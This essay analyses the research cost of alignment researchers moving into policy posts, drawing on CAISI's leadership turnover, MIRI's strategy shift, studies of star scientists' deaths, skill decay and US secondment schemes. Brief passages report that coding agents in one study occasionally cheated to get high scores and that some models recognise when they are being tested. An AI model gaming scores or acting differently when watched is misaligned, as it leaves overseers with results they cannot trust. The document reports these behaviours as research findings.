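Burns is younger, and his work was squarely on alignment. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he looked for ways to make language models honest, which he discusses in *Collin Burns on Alignment Research*. His best-known paper from that time describes a way to search a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Such a pattern might reveal which statements the model represents as true, even when its written answers are false. He later led OpenAI's work on training strong models under weaker supervision, the same problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to AI agents. He joined Anthropic in December 2024 and was still there when the Commerce Department chose him in April 2026 to direct CAISI.

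Accounts of what happened next differ. The Daily Signal reported that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to Hansen's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Later reports mostly followed the Post's version. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out after four days.

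The Post's explanation fits the circumstances better. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defence Secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A department does not usually replace the director it has selected within a week without a strong reason, and this one gave none in its official statement. It is odd, though, that anyone in the White House needed to discover where Burns had worked, since the job was on his public LinkedIn profile.

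Burns gave up a research job at Anthropic, a leading company, for four days in government. The reports of his removal do not mention whether he went back to Anthropic. How much research time he lost depends mostly on that, because four days away are trivial, but three months between jobs would not be.

The formula can include the chance of such a failure. In the two-year example, P has to exceed 1.94R. Suppose the post has a one in three chance of ending almost at once for political reasons, before the researcher has achieved anything, and that she then loses three months of research before settling into a new job. The threshold rises only to about 2.1R. If getting back takes a full year, it rises to about 2.6R.

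The field loses more when a researcher keeps her post but loses her influence than when she is dismissed, because dismissal, though more painful for her, frees the rest of her time. Suppose the one in three chance is instead that officials ignore her for the full two years. She then gives up all the research she would have done and adds nothing in return, and the threshold rises to about 2.9R. Someone entering a politically exposed post should therefore decide in advance what would make her leave, and arrange a place to return to.

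Events at CAISI after Burns left show how a post can lose much of its value. Fall had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, and had no known tie to an AI company in dispute with the White House. He resigned in July 2026, three months after his appointment. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department had not mentioned a time limit when it announced him as the next director in April.

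Fall's short term included at least one urgent task other than testing models. In June the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Fall was involved in talks with the company's executives about restoring access, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing Politico. Commerce lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks. An alignment researcher in his job would have had to spend those weeks the same way, without using much of her technical knowledge.

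CAISI was also missing from Gold Eagle, one of the administration's main AI projects that summer. At the launch, the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out. Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government, and reporting and fixing such flaws is close to CAISI's own cybersecurity work.

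In July the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but by early November it still had not, and the head of NIST was filling in. By then, members of Congress had asked why the centre no longer published its reports on the safety of AI systems. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money, in which case P for its scientists could rise again.

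Christiano's experience suggests that this risk is smaller below the top. VentureBeat described his original post as non-political, and he kept a position at the institute through a change of administration that replaced its leaders and changed its name. One person at each level is weak evidence. But a new government has much more reason to choose its own director than to replace the people who know how to run the tests, so a researcher who wants two full years of useful work may do better in a less senior job.

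### MIRI's turn away from research

MIRI worked on alignment long before the large AI companies had safety teams, looking for a mathematical account of how a very capable system would reason and pursue goals. In December 2020 its leaders reported that a major research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out new priorities in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, with policy first, public communication second and research third.

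He explained that MIRI's leaders thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make enough progress before someone built AI more capable than people. They concluded that governments would have to agree to halt work on such systems, and that more research would achieve little unless policy gave it more time. Irving had also worried about slow progress, but he was hopeful about research and chose a post where he could keep doing some.

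Only some of MIRI's researchers followed the organisation into policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had led its research, turned to persuading the public and published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The agent foundations group, which worked on the theory of reasoning and goals, left MIRI in 2024 to continue independently. The field did not lose the group's research outright, but the group had to find new support for it.

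MIRI also built a technical governance team, which studies how an international halt could work. The team has written about how countries could check that others are complying with an agreement on AI development, for example by monitoring advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. It has examined what tests of AI systems can and cannot show about catastrophic risk, and in 2025 it published a draft treaty that would limit the scale of AI training. Although these are policy papers, writing them requires knowing how developers train models and where a violator might hide computing power.

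If MIRI's leaders were right about their research, leaving it for policy work had an opportunity cost close to zero. When R is near zero, so is the threshold of 1.94R, and even policy work with a small chance of success would be an improvement. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose project has stalled and who has no better one in mind is a better candidate for a policy job than an equally able colleague whose experiments are going well.

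The leaders' pessimism about their own programme deserves some weight, because people who have spent years on a project usually have strong reasons to keep believing in it. It is weaker evidence about other people's research, which they knew less well. Those who had worked on agent foundations evidently thought it worth continuing. Resolution's founders also listed the subject as a promising area in 2026, two years after the group left MIRI, and argued that some of its ideas could be applied to current language models. If they are right, the research had more value than MIRI's leaders believed when they made it their lowest priority.

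## Studies of what a field loses when a leading scientist leaves

The careers of Irving and Christiano cannot show what their colleagues would have produced if the two had stayed. Comparing colleagues' output before and after a departure doesn't isolate its effect either. If a scientist quits because her field has run out of good problems, her colleagues would have published less even if she had stayed.

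Scientists may leave a field because it is running out of ideas, which makes it hard to tell whether their departure caused any later decline. Economists have therefore studied scientists who died suddenly, for example from a heart attack, because the timing of these deaths is unrelated to how the field was doing. If a dead scientist's colleagues then do worse than similar scientists elsewhere, her absence is the most likely cause. Two studies of this kind cover American biomedical research, where records of papers, grants and jobs go back decades.

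### What coauthors lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died between 1979 and 2003. They began with about 10,000 "superstars", roughly 5 per cent of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. They kept those who died at 67 or younger while still doing research, then dropped those whose deaths their colleagues could have anticipated. The final 112 died at an average age of 57 and had published about 140 papers each on average.

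These stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, an average of 47 each. Azoulay and colleagues matched 96 per cent of them to a scientist whose star coauthor was still alive. The two had to be at a similar career stage, have similar output up to the year of the death, and have worked about as often and as recently with similarly prominent stars. To adjust for quality, the economists gave more weight to papers in journals whose articles are cited more.

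After a star scientist died, coauthors' output fell by about 8 per cent relative to their matches. Some of the decline came from joint papers the star could no longer write, but output still fell by about 5 per cent when those papers were excluded. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and there was no sign of recovery. Azoulay and colleagues found no effect when they gave the matched group invented dates of death.

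The size of the drop in output is surprising because most coauthors had only loose ties to the star. The typical coauthor had written only one paper with the star, and on average their last joint paper was nine years old. The drop differed little between the closest and most recent collaborators and the rest, and the differences were statistically insignificant. Close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more if coauthors had mainly missed the star's skills on current projects.

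Losing a star's help with grants and introductions does not seem to be the main reason coauthors do worse. Coauthors did no worse after losing a star who had recently sat on a panel that awards federal health grants, or who had connected many other scientists, than after losing other stars. Former trainees also did no worse than other coauthors. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* found that coauthors' networks developed in much the same way whether the star had died or was still active, which suggests that introductions were not the main thing they had lost.

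Overlap in subject mattered more. *Superstar Extinction* estimates that the quarter of coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's lost about 17 per cent of their output, compared with 6.5 per cent for the others. (The paper's text puts the extra loss at 12.2 per cent, but the coefficient implies about 11.) Coauthors of the most cited stars lost about 11 per cent and those of less cited stars about 3, though that difference is only marginally significant. The size of the star's grants made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that coauthors had mostly lost a source of ideas, but they call the case circumstantial and could not test whether stars had influenced journal editors.

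Oettl studied the coauthors of 149 scientists who died, and used the acknowledgments in other people's papers to measure how helpful each scientist had been. After a very helpful scientist died, the quality of the coauthors' work fell. A researcher's publication list could therefore be a poor guide to what her colleagues would lose if she took a policy job.

The effect found in biomedicine may not exist in every science. *Don't follow the leader* (2023) analysed more than 250,000 physics abstracts and found that physicists who write with stars publish more and are cited more than other physicists, but that this advantage disappears when their papers with the stars are excluded. This is weaker evidence than studies of sudden deaths provide, because it compares different people and cannot show how the coauthors would have done without the stars.

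### Outsiders who move in

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to a star scientist's research area after the star's death, including the work of people who had never collaborated with the star. They used 452 deaths, of which about 41 per cent were sudden and most of the rest followed a long illness. The main results held when they analysed the two kinds of death separately.

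They took each paper that a star's laboratory had produced in the last five years of the star's life, used an algorithm to find other papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, and treated these as a subfield. The subfields are narrow. For example, a paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of the biologist Ira Herskowitz, had 72 related articles. They compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar subfields whose star was alive.

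After a star scientist died, former coauthors published 20.7 per cent less in the star's subfields, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Coauthors had written only about 11 per cent of the earlier papers, so the increase among everyone else made up for their decline. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. It also excludes the star's own papers, so it does not show that a subfield produced more than it would have if the star had lived.

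The 20.7 per cent fall is much larger than the one in *Superstar Extinction*, but that study counted everything that coauthors published, while the later one counted only their papers in the star's subfields. A coauthor who switches to another topic therefore lowers the later study's count more.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. These outsiders worked on the subfield's mainstream questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and were less likely to cite the star. The number of their papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

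Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. Few stars could have kept them out directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on a federal grant panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders' output rose by about 13 per cent where the star had been among the more highly cited, and by only about 4 per cent elsewhere. The subfields that gained most were those where the star's work had been losing momentum before the death. By analogy, an alignment researcher whose programme is losing momentum may leave more room for others than one whose programme is going well.

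The newcomers did not publish more in total. Their papers in the star's subfield replaced, at least in part, papers they would have written on other topics. Biomedical science may still have gained from the newer ideas they brought.

### Adding colleagues and newcomers to the formula

In the formula, the field loses (1 − r)R a year when a researcher leaves. If R is only her own output, the studies of star deaths suggest adding two terms, both as shares of R. The first, c, is the output her colleagues lose, and the second, n, is the output newcomers add because she has left. The annual loss is then (1 − r + c − n)R, which is the same as replacing r with r − c + n.

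For a star, c could be large. If forty-seven coauthors each lose about 5 per cent of their output, their combined loss equals the output of about two and a half coauthors. This overstates the field's loss, because a paper with three of these coauthors counts three times. But a small loss per colleague can still add up to more than the star's own output.

Suppose an alignment researcher has ten colleagues as productive as she is, and each loses 5 per cent of their output when she leaves. Then c is 0.5. With r at 0.3, the adjusted value is −0.2, so the field loses more than her own output. With s at 0.6, the threshold for a permanent move rises from 1.75R to 3R.

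If newcomers add as much as her colleagues lose, n is also 0.5 and the threshold returns to 1.75R. But this assumes that none of the newcomers came from other alignment projects. If half of their new work replaces equally valuable alignment research, n is only 0.25 and the threshold is about 2.4R. r already includes the work of anyone her employer hires to replace her.

### Scientists who left for administration or industry

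Studies of living scientists who leave are more comparable to a move into policy, but they lack the main advantage of studying sudden deaths, because these scientists chose to leave. Most of these studies also measure something other than c or n.

A German study of university deans by Backes-Gellner, Bäker and Pull, described in the University of Copenhagen's University Post, found that research output fell on average after the appointment and found no sign that weaker researchers were more likely to become deans. In American business schools, by contrast, each extra paper in a leading journal went with a 6 per cent lower likelihood of becoming an associate dean, according to data on more than 4,000 professors between 1990 and 2017 reported in Times Higher Education's *Associate deans ‘less likely to be top research performers’*. A simple comparison of administrators' research output with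 their colleagues' would therefore partly reflect who takes the job, not just the job's effect.

A scientist who becomes an administrator can also help other people's research. *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (2014) followed 58 American universities over 15 years and found that a department's research improved when its incoming head was highly cited. Improving departments may attract highly cited heads, although the result held after adjusting for personal and institutional characteristics. If the head does cause the improvement, an alignment researcher who runs a government research team could plausibly produce a similar gain, but one who works in a minister's private office probably could not, because there are no researchers there to lead.

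The evidence closest to alignment concerns AI professors who left North American universities for companies. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 221 left between 2004 and 2018. Afterwards, AI start-ups founded by graduates of the affected universities raised less early funding. The effect was largest when a tenured professor had left four to six years before the founder graduated, around when many doctoral students would have started. It was also strongest for founders with PhDs and for start-ups in deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

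This matters because *Superstar Extinction* left out most of the people a scientist trains. It covered only other faculty members, so it included former students only if they had become faculty themselves. If students also lose when their teacher leaves, c is larger than the coauthor figures imply. But start-up funding is a poor measure of research, and the professors may have left universities that were already in decline.

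*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), citing data from Gofman and Jin, reports that the harm from losing an AI professor was greater when the university hired a replacement who was untenured or from a lower-ranked institution, so filling the post was not enough to make up for the loss. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) finds that companies tend to hire high-impact researchers, so an equally good replacement may have been hard to find.

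These studies support the view that research loses something when a scientist leaves, both in her own work and in her students' later work. They do not test whether outsiders enter the field after a living scientist leaves, so the evidence for n comes almost entirely from cases where a scientist died.

### How far the results apply to alignment research

Most alignment researchers who consider policy jobs are not the equivalent of a biomedical superstar. Azoulay and colleagues expected the deaths of ordinary coauthors to have a smaller effect, and the 3 per cent fall among coauthors of less cited stars is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a junior researcher, c is probably close to zero. Her senior colleagues would be least affected, since *Superstar Extinction* found that the loss shrank with the coauthor's age and vanished for those more than 25 years into their careers. For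 a leading alignment researcher, c would be larger, especially because so many of her colleagues are young.

She is also still alive, so if her colleagues mainly need her ideas, an occasional conversation could prevent much of their loss. If her continued advice prevents four-fifths of the loss in the example with ten colleagues, c falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and, without any newcomers, the threshold falls from 3R to 2R. Government work may limit how much she can advise them. For example, an official who evaluates a company's models may have to be careful about helping her former team there.

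A scientist who changes jobs, unlike one who dies, can also take her contacts with her. Sharoni (2023), in *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity*, points out that an inventor who relocates may be a loss to old collaborators but may also connect them to a new place. Zacchia (2018) found that when star inventors moved to a new city, their collaborators there produced more patents of their own, and the gain lasted. A researcher who joins AISI could have a similar effect on its scientists, which would offset some of the loss at her old laboratory. But she could also recruit former colleagues, as Irving did when he left AISI, and her old team would then lose them too.

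A leading researcher who moves into policy is still alive, which could also discourage newcomers. If outsiders avoid an area because she dominates it, they may keep avoiding it while she is on a two-year government posting and expected to return. The effect could be stronger if she controls research grants in her new job.

Alignment probably has fewer outsiders waiting to move in than medical research does. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and when a star scientist died, others could move into the subfield from many neighbouring ones. Alignment had about 600 technical staff in 2025 and, as Wen and colleagues wrote, more promising directions than people to pursue them, so someone who wants to start a project seldom has to wait for a famous researcher to leave. Machine learning could supply many newcomers, but they would need a reason to switch. Outsiders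 also seemed to enter less readily where a subfield's scientists often wrote papers together, though the difference was not statistically significant. Alignment is close-knit, which is another reason to expect a small n.

Alignment research is a young field, which makes the comparison even harder. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a few influential leaders may help a new field by giving its members shared assumptions and methods to build on. A departure that brings new ideas into a mature area of cell biology could leave a young line of alignment research without the person who knew why the early experiments had failed.

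Company research differs from university research in ways that affect both r and n. Azoulay and colleagues caution that access rules probably favour insiders where research needs expensive equipment, and that they do not know whether their findings apply to industrial research. The closest they had to such a field was large clinical trials, where the pattern was similar but the estimates were imprecise. If an alignment project depends on a company's unreleased models, an outsider cannot take it over when its leader goes to a ministry, and may not know it existed.

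However, the company can give the project to someone else, and has a commercial reason to do so if the work matters to its products. *Filling the Gap* (2022), which studies the loss of collaborators in corporate research, argues that the people who remain gain bargaining power because the employer needs them to keep the project going. They may get more resources or better conditions, which would partly make up for losing a teammate. An alignment team's bargaining power depends on how much the company wants its work. A team that makes the company's main model more reliable will probably get a new leader and perhaps a larger budget, but one whose results might delay a release has less bargaining power, and its project may end when its leader leaves.

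## Studies of skill decay and interrupted careers

Studies of departing scientists measure what other people lose, whereas L in the formula is what a researcher herself loses when she returns from a policy job. The earlier examples assumed that she restarts at 70 per cent of her old rate and recovers within a year. There appears to be no study of how quickly alignment researchers lose or regain their skills, so any check on that assumption has to come from data on trainees, job adverts and scientists in other fields.

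While an alignment researcher is away in a policy job, she may forget methods she no longer practises, and the field may change so that what she remembers is less useful. Suppose she knows 60 of the 100 methods in use when she leaves, and the field adds 40 more before she returns. If she forgets nothing, the share she knows still falls from 60 per cent to 43 per cent. If she also forgets ten methods, it falls to 36 per cent. Practising the old methods in the evenings would prevent the forgetting, but it would not teach her the 40 new ones.

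### Forgetting through disuse

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the standard source on forgetting, combines 178 results from experiments covering 8,719 people. Participants learned a task, took a test, went without practice for a while and took the test again. The review expresses each loss as the fall in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores varied.

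After more than a year without practice, the average score had fallen by 1.27 standard deviations. (The paper's abstract gives 1.4, but its table of results gives 1.27.) If scores follow a normal curve, the average person would then do worse than about 90 per cent of people who had just finished training. That is a large loss, but it can't be converted into an estimate of lost research output, because a test score shows how people rank and not how much work they would produce.

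The evidence on long gaps is also thin. The figure of 1.27 comes from three results covering 275 people, whereas half of the 178 results concern gaps of one to seven days. The average loss was 1.01 after those short gaps and almost the same, 1.03, after six months to a year. This may not mean that most of the loss happens within a week, because the experiments with long gaps may have used different tasks from the ones with short gaps, and there were too few results to separate the effects of time and task.

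The type of task made a clear difference. Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. The loss was 1.00 on tests of accuracy and 0.32 on tests of speed. Research is cognitive work in which accuracy matters more than speed, so it falls in the category with the larger loss in both comparisons. If research skill behaves like these tasks, returning researchers may regain their pace before their reliability, and a count of their papers would not show the remaining loss.

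There are good reasons to expect a smaller loss among researchers, though. About 88 per cent of the results came from laboratories, where the tasks included mazes, typing and dismantling a machine gun. Most participants had only just learned the task, whereas an alignment researcher may have practised for ten years. Earlier reviewers thought the most important protection against forgetting was practice beyond basic competence, but Arthur and colleagues could not test this properly because few experiments reported it. Their review also left out experiments in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap. An official who still reads alignment papers and argues about them with former colleagues is doing something close to rehearsal.

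Training for real jobs seems to last better. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from studies relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. The loss had no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that without practice, people lose half of their gains from training after about six and a half months when tested on accuracy, and after 13 months when tested on speed. But it covers only skills that involve movement, so it has little bearing on research skills.

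A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested knowledge closer to a researcher's technical knowledge. Final-year students took a mechanics exam very similar to one they had taken as freshmen. According to AFT's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, biology students, who had probably had little use for mechanics in the seven semesters since, had lost about 55 per cent of their ability to solve the problems. The article presents the study as evidence that people remember material better when they keep using it, as physics students would have done. Mechanics had not changed in those years, so the biology students' loss came entirely from forgetting. They had also taken only one required course, so they are a poor match for someone who has used statistics every week of her career.

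None of these tests measures how long relearning takes, and L depends on that as much as on the initial drop. A researcher who fails a test on her first day back but passes it by the end of the week has lost very little.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Economists became interested in obsolescence partly because it might explain why career breaks set people back more in some occupations than in others. McDowell (1982), in *Obsolescence of knowledge and career publication profiles*, compared how quickly citations to older work fall off in different academic fields, and used the differences to infer how harmful a career interruption is in each. Citations fell off faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English, as Deming and Noray (2020) note in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*. A physicist who takes two years off should therefore have more to catch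 up on than a historian. McFarland and Pearlman (2020), in *Knowledge Obsolescence and Women’s Occupational Sorting*, assembled citation data from many more years to ask whether such differences help explain why women and men work in different occupations.

The usual measure of how fast a literature dates is its cited half-life. If a journal's half-life is five years, half of the citations it receives in a given year go to articles less than five years old. According to Price's *New Research Article* (2015), Davis and Cochran examined 13,455 journals from 1997 to 2013 and found an average half-life of 6.5 years, which was rising slowly. If citations fall off at a constant rate, a researcher in an average field who read nothing for two years would have missed about a fifth of the work her colleagues now cite.

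Alignment knowledge almost certainly goes out of date faster than that, though there seems to be no published estimate of its half-life. She would be unfamiliar with half of the work if the half-life were two years, and with three-quarters of it if the half-life were one year.

Citations overstate how quickly knowledge loses its value, because scientists stop citing some results once everyone has accepted them, even though those results are still useful to know. In alignment, much of what a company researcher knows about training a model never appears in a paper, so citations miss it.

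Deming and Noray measured skill obsolescence by comparing the skills listed in about 22.7 million American job adverts from 2007 and 2019, adjusting for employer, occupation and city. They counted a skill as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 adverts in 2019 and had been absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. In 2019, 47 per cent of adverts for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 per cent in education and law. About 16 per cent of the 2007 adverts for computing and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as programming in Adobe Flash.

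In computing and engineering, employers asked for a new skill in about 41 per cent of job adverts, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with 12 or more years of experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29 per cent for beginners to 24 per cent for people with four or more years of experience. A senior alignment researcher who returns to a hands-on job should therefore expect employers to want current skills from her, as they would from a beginner.

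Pay followed a similar pattern. Using census surveys from 2009 to 2017, Deming and Noray found that computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 per cent more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33 per cent more by age 50. The decline came from the jobs rather than the degrees. People with other degrees who worked in computing or engineering started with a premium of about 40 per cent, which halved within a decade. For computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other occupations, the pay advantage grew with age. This suggests that a technical education can hold its value in a policy job even as the person becomes less employable in a laboratory.

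Pay is only a rough measure of skill, and Deming and Noray accept that differences in training and promotion probably explain part of the pattern. The people they studied had also mostly stayed at work and learned on the job. When someone leaves technical work, their skills go out of date in the same way, but they no longer learn new technical skills on the job.

In Deming and Noray's model, a worker's productivity in year t is proportional to [H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1), where H is what she knew at the start, a is what she learns each year, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that change each year. They did not design the model for career breaks, but it can describe one if a is zero while she is away.

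Suppose a researcher leaves for two years. If 20 per cent of the tasks in her field change each year, she returns at 64 per cent of her old productivity. If 5 per cent change, she returns at 90 per cent. This agrees with McDowell, but the knowledge her colleagues gained in those two years also goes out of date. After another two years, their lead over her has lost more than a third of its value in the fast-changing field and a tenth in the slow one. A fast-changing field may therefore be harder to return to at first but easier to catch up in later, if she can still learn as quickly as before.

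Some evidence suggests that technical people can learn new skills quickly. Research by Horton and Tambe, cited by Deming and Noray, found that when Apple announced it would stop supporting Flash, demand for Flash programmers collapsed but their wages did not suffer, because they quickly learned other skills. Welch and Ureta (2002), in *The obsolescence of skill*, found from American wages that more educated people both acquire skills and lose them faster. But the Flash programmers were still programming when they had to switch, whereas a returning official would be learning the new tools after two years away from technical work.

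### What happens after a break

*Interrupted Work Careers* (Mincer and Ofek, 1982) gives the most direct picture of recovery. It tracks the wages of married American women who stopped working and later returned. Their wages were lower on return than when they had left, and the drop was larger after longer breaks. Wages then grew unusually fast, which Mincer and Ofek interpret as the repair of eroded skills, but the women never fully regained their earning potential.

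Few of these women were scientists, and employers may pay returning women less for reasons unrelated to skill. The incomplete recovery still matters because the earlier value of L assumed a full recovery. Suppose a researcher again starts at 70 per cent, but recovers only to 97 per cent after a year and stays there for the next 20 years. L rises from 0.15R to about 0.77R, and the threshold for a two-year post rises from 1.94R to about 2.7R. A permanent loss too small for her or her employer to notice would add far more to L than her difficult first year back.

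Scientists who were mothers during the American baby boom provide a more hopeful comparison. Kim and Moser (2021), in *Women in Science. Lessons from the Baby Boom*, linked biographies of 83,000 scientists in 1956 to their patents and publications. Most scientists were most productive in their mid-thirties, but mothers became more productive after 35 and stayed productive through their forties and fifties. Kim and Moser think the most likely reason is that raising children takes less work as they grow up.

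Those late gains would be hard to explain if research ability faded irreversibly during years of low output. However, many of these women had presumably kept up some research while their children were young, and those who had given up science altogether by 1956 would probably not appear in the data. The slow years also hurt the mothers' chances of tenure. Only 27 per cent of those in academic jobs got it, compared with 48 per cent of fathers and 46 per cent of women without children. A returning alignment researcher could similarly recover her skills and still lose senior posts to people who had published without a gap.

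Researchers can become less productive when they start on unfamiliar problems, even if they never leave research. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, with other leading mathematicians who had been contenders for it. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the winners published less. One reason was that the winners took up topics they did not know, and even mathematicians of their ability produced fewer papers while learning a new area. An alignment researcher may also publish less for a time if her old topic has disappeared when she returns from policy work. But the medallists chose to explore and had less need to publish once they had won, so their decline in output does not show that they had lost any ability.

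The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted many scientists at once. In surveys by Gao and colleagues, scientists who did not work on COVID-19 had started 36 per cent fewer new projects in 2020 than the year before. Their publication numbers had mostly recovered by then, because papers come from projects that began earlier. Counting only papers would therefore have made the disruption look nearly over.

The same delay can distort any estimate of L. Suppose a researcher starts projects at a steady rate and each one produces a paper 18 months later. She leaves for a six-month post in January 2027, and her co-authors finish the work already under way. Her papers keep appearing at the usual rate through June 2028, so an estimate based on her first year back would show no loss. The gap comes in the second half of 2028, when the projects she did not start would have been published.

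After a longer post, a paper count can instead overstate L. If she is away for two years, her old projects finish before she returns, and she publishes nothing for her first 18 months back even if her skills are intact. Most of that gap reflects research she did not do while she was away, which the formula already includes, so adding it to L would count it twice. A better measure of L is how many projects she starts after returning and how good they are, compared with those of similar colleagues who stayed.

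### Which research skills last

Research skills are worth rating on both how quickly people forget them and how quickly they go out of date. People forget mathematics even though it stays current, whereas knowledge of a particular model goes out of date even if they remember it perfectly. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Skill | Fades without practice | Loses value as the field moves |
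|---|---|---|
| Programming tools | Yes | Quickly |
| Knowledge of current models | Slightly | Very quickly |
| Running experiments | Yes | In part |
| Mathematics and statistics | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Choosing problems | Unclear | In part |
| Judging evidence | Unclear | Slowly |

Knowledge of current models probably goes out of date fastest. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested. A researcher who left in early 2024 and came back two years later would know how to test models that did not recognise this, and might trust a result that her colleagues had learned to doubt.

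Experimental know-how varies more in how long it stays useful. The habit of treating a surprisingly good result as a probable bug is useful with any model, but knowledge of which training settings work becomes outdated when developers change how they build models.

Choosing research problems depends on knowing what others have recently tried, and that knowledge goes out of date. But good problems can outlast the systems they were first meant for. Resolution's founders, for example, still saw promise in agent foundations two years after the group studying it left MIRI. A researcher who had spent those two years in a ministry would have lost little of her knowledge of the subject.

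Some policy jobs give people more practice at judgement than research does. An official who reviews a safety case every month regularly practises finding the weak step in an argument. But unlike an experimenter, who can run a test again, she may seldom find out whether she was right. She could therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate, and none of the studies of skill decay would detect this because they measure tasks with known answers.

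### How coding agents change the cost of returning

AI agents can now do some of the work that a returning researcher may have forgotten how to do. If she no longer remembers how to set up a training run, she can ask an agent like those in the study by Chen and colleagues to do it. Researchers who stayed may also have stopped writing much of their own code. L depends on how far behind them she is, so the field loses less from her forgetting if they are out of practice too.

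But she still has to notice when the agent has done the job badly, and MATS's interviewees said experienced engineers were better at this. She may not mind losing the ability to write training code, but if she can no longer read it closely, she could accept a high score that an agent got by cheating, as occasionally happened in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. So the engineering skill worth preserving is the ability to check code, and she could keep it up by reviewing a former colleague's experiment now and then.

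Losing familiarity with current systems probably matters more than it used to. A returning researcher now has to know the agents she works with as well as the models she studies, including which tasks the agents do reliably and how they tend to fail. An agent can summarise two years of papers for her in an afternoon, which should shorten the reading, but it is less reliable at describing its own weaknesses.

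These changes could roughly cancel out. Suppose half of her initial 30 per cent shortfall comes from rusty engineering skills and half from unfamiliarity with current systems. If agents remove four-fifths of the first half and faster progress doubles the second, she restarts 33 per cent below her old rate instead of 30. L rises from 0.15R to about 0.17R, and the threshold for a two-year post barely changes. If she also needs two years to recover instead of one, L rises to 0.33R and the threshold to about 2.2R.

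The kind of policy job probably affects L more than coding agents do. An evaluation scientist at AISI tests several companies' models before release, so she may return knowing more about current systems than colleagues at a university. Irving's quick return to research fits this pattern, since he kept doing research in government. A legislative staffer uses almost none of her research skills and sees few unreleased models. If she restarts research at half her old rate and takes two years to recover, L is 0.5R and the threshold is about 2.4R.

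A junior researcher stands to lose proportionally more than a senior one. Much of her value to a team lies in running experiments quickly with current tools, a skill that goes out of date, and she has had less time to practise any skill enough to retain it. A senior researcher can return to choosing problems and judging results while junior colleagues handle the tools, though she will have to relearn the tools if she wants to run experiments herself.

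## Secondments and policy fellowships, and who returns to research

A secondment keeps a researcher's old post open, and this guaranteed return to research removes much of the risk of taking a policy job. The United States has run one secondment scheme for more than 50 years, and auditors and economists have examined it.

### How an American secondment works

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can borrow someone for up to two years, then extend the loan by up to two more if she and her employer agree. She stays on her employer's payroll at her usual salary, and the agency reimburses most of the cost.

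Only some employers can lend staff this way, according to *National Science Foundation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Eligible employers include state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits that offer research, advice or training to governments or universities. For-profit companies are not eligible, so a company laboratory such as Google DeepMind cannot lend a researcher to an American agency under the Act. The researcher would normally have to resign or take unpaid leave and join the government as an employee. A non-profit such as FAR.AI might qualify, depending on how much of its work fits the definition.

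The scheme lets an academic, such as a professor of machine learning, spend two years in Washington without a pay cut, which removes one of the usual objections to government work. In 2017, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, had 162 people on loan under the Act. GAO found that 63 of them earned more than $187,000, the most the government could pay its own senior executives. Those 63 earned $224,000 on average, and 36 of them worked in computing or engineering.

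### What NSF's rotators do

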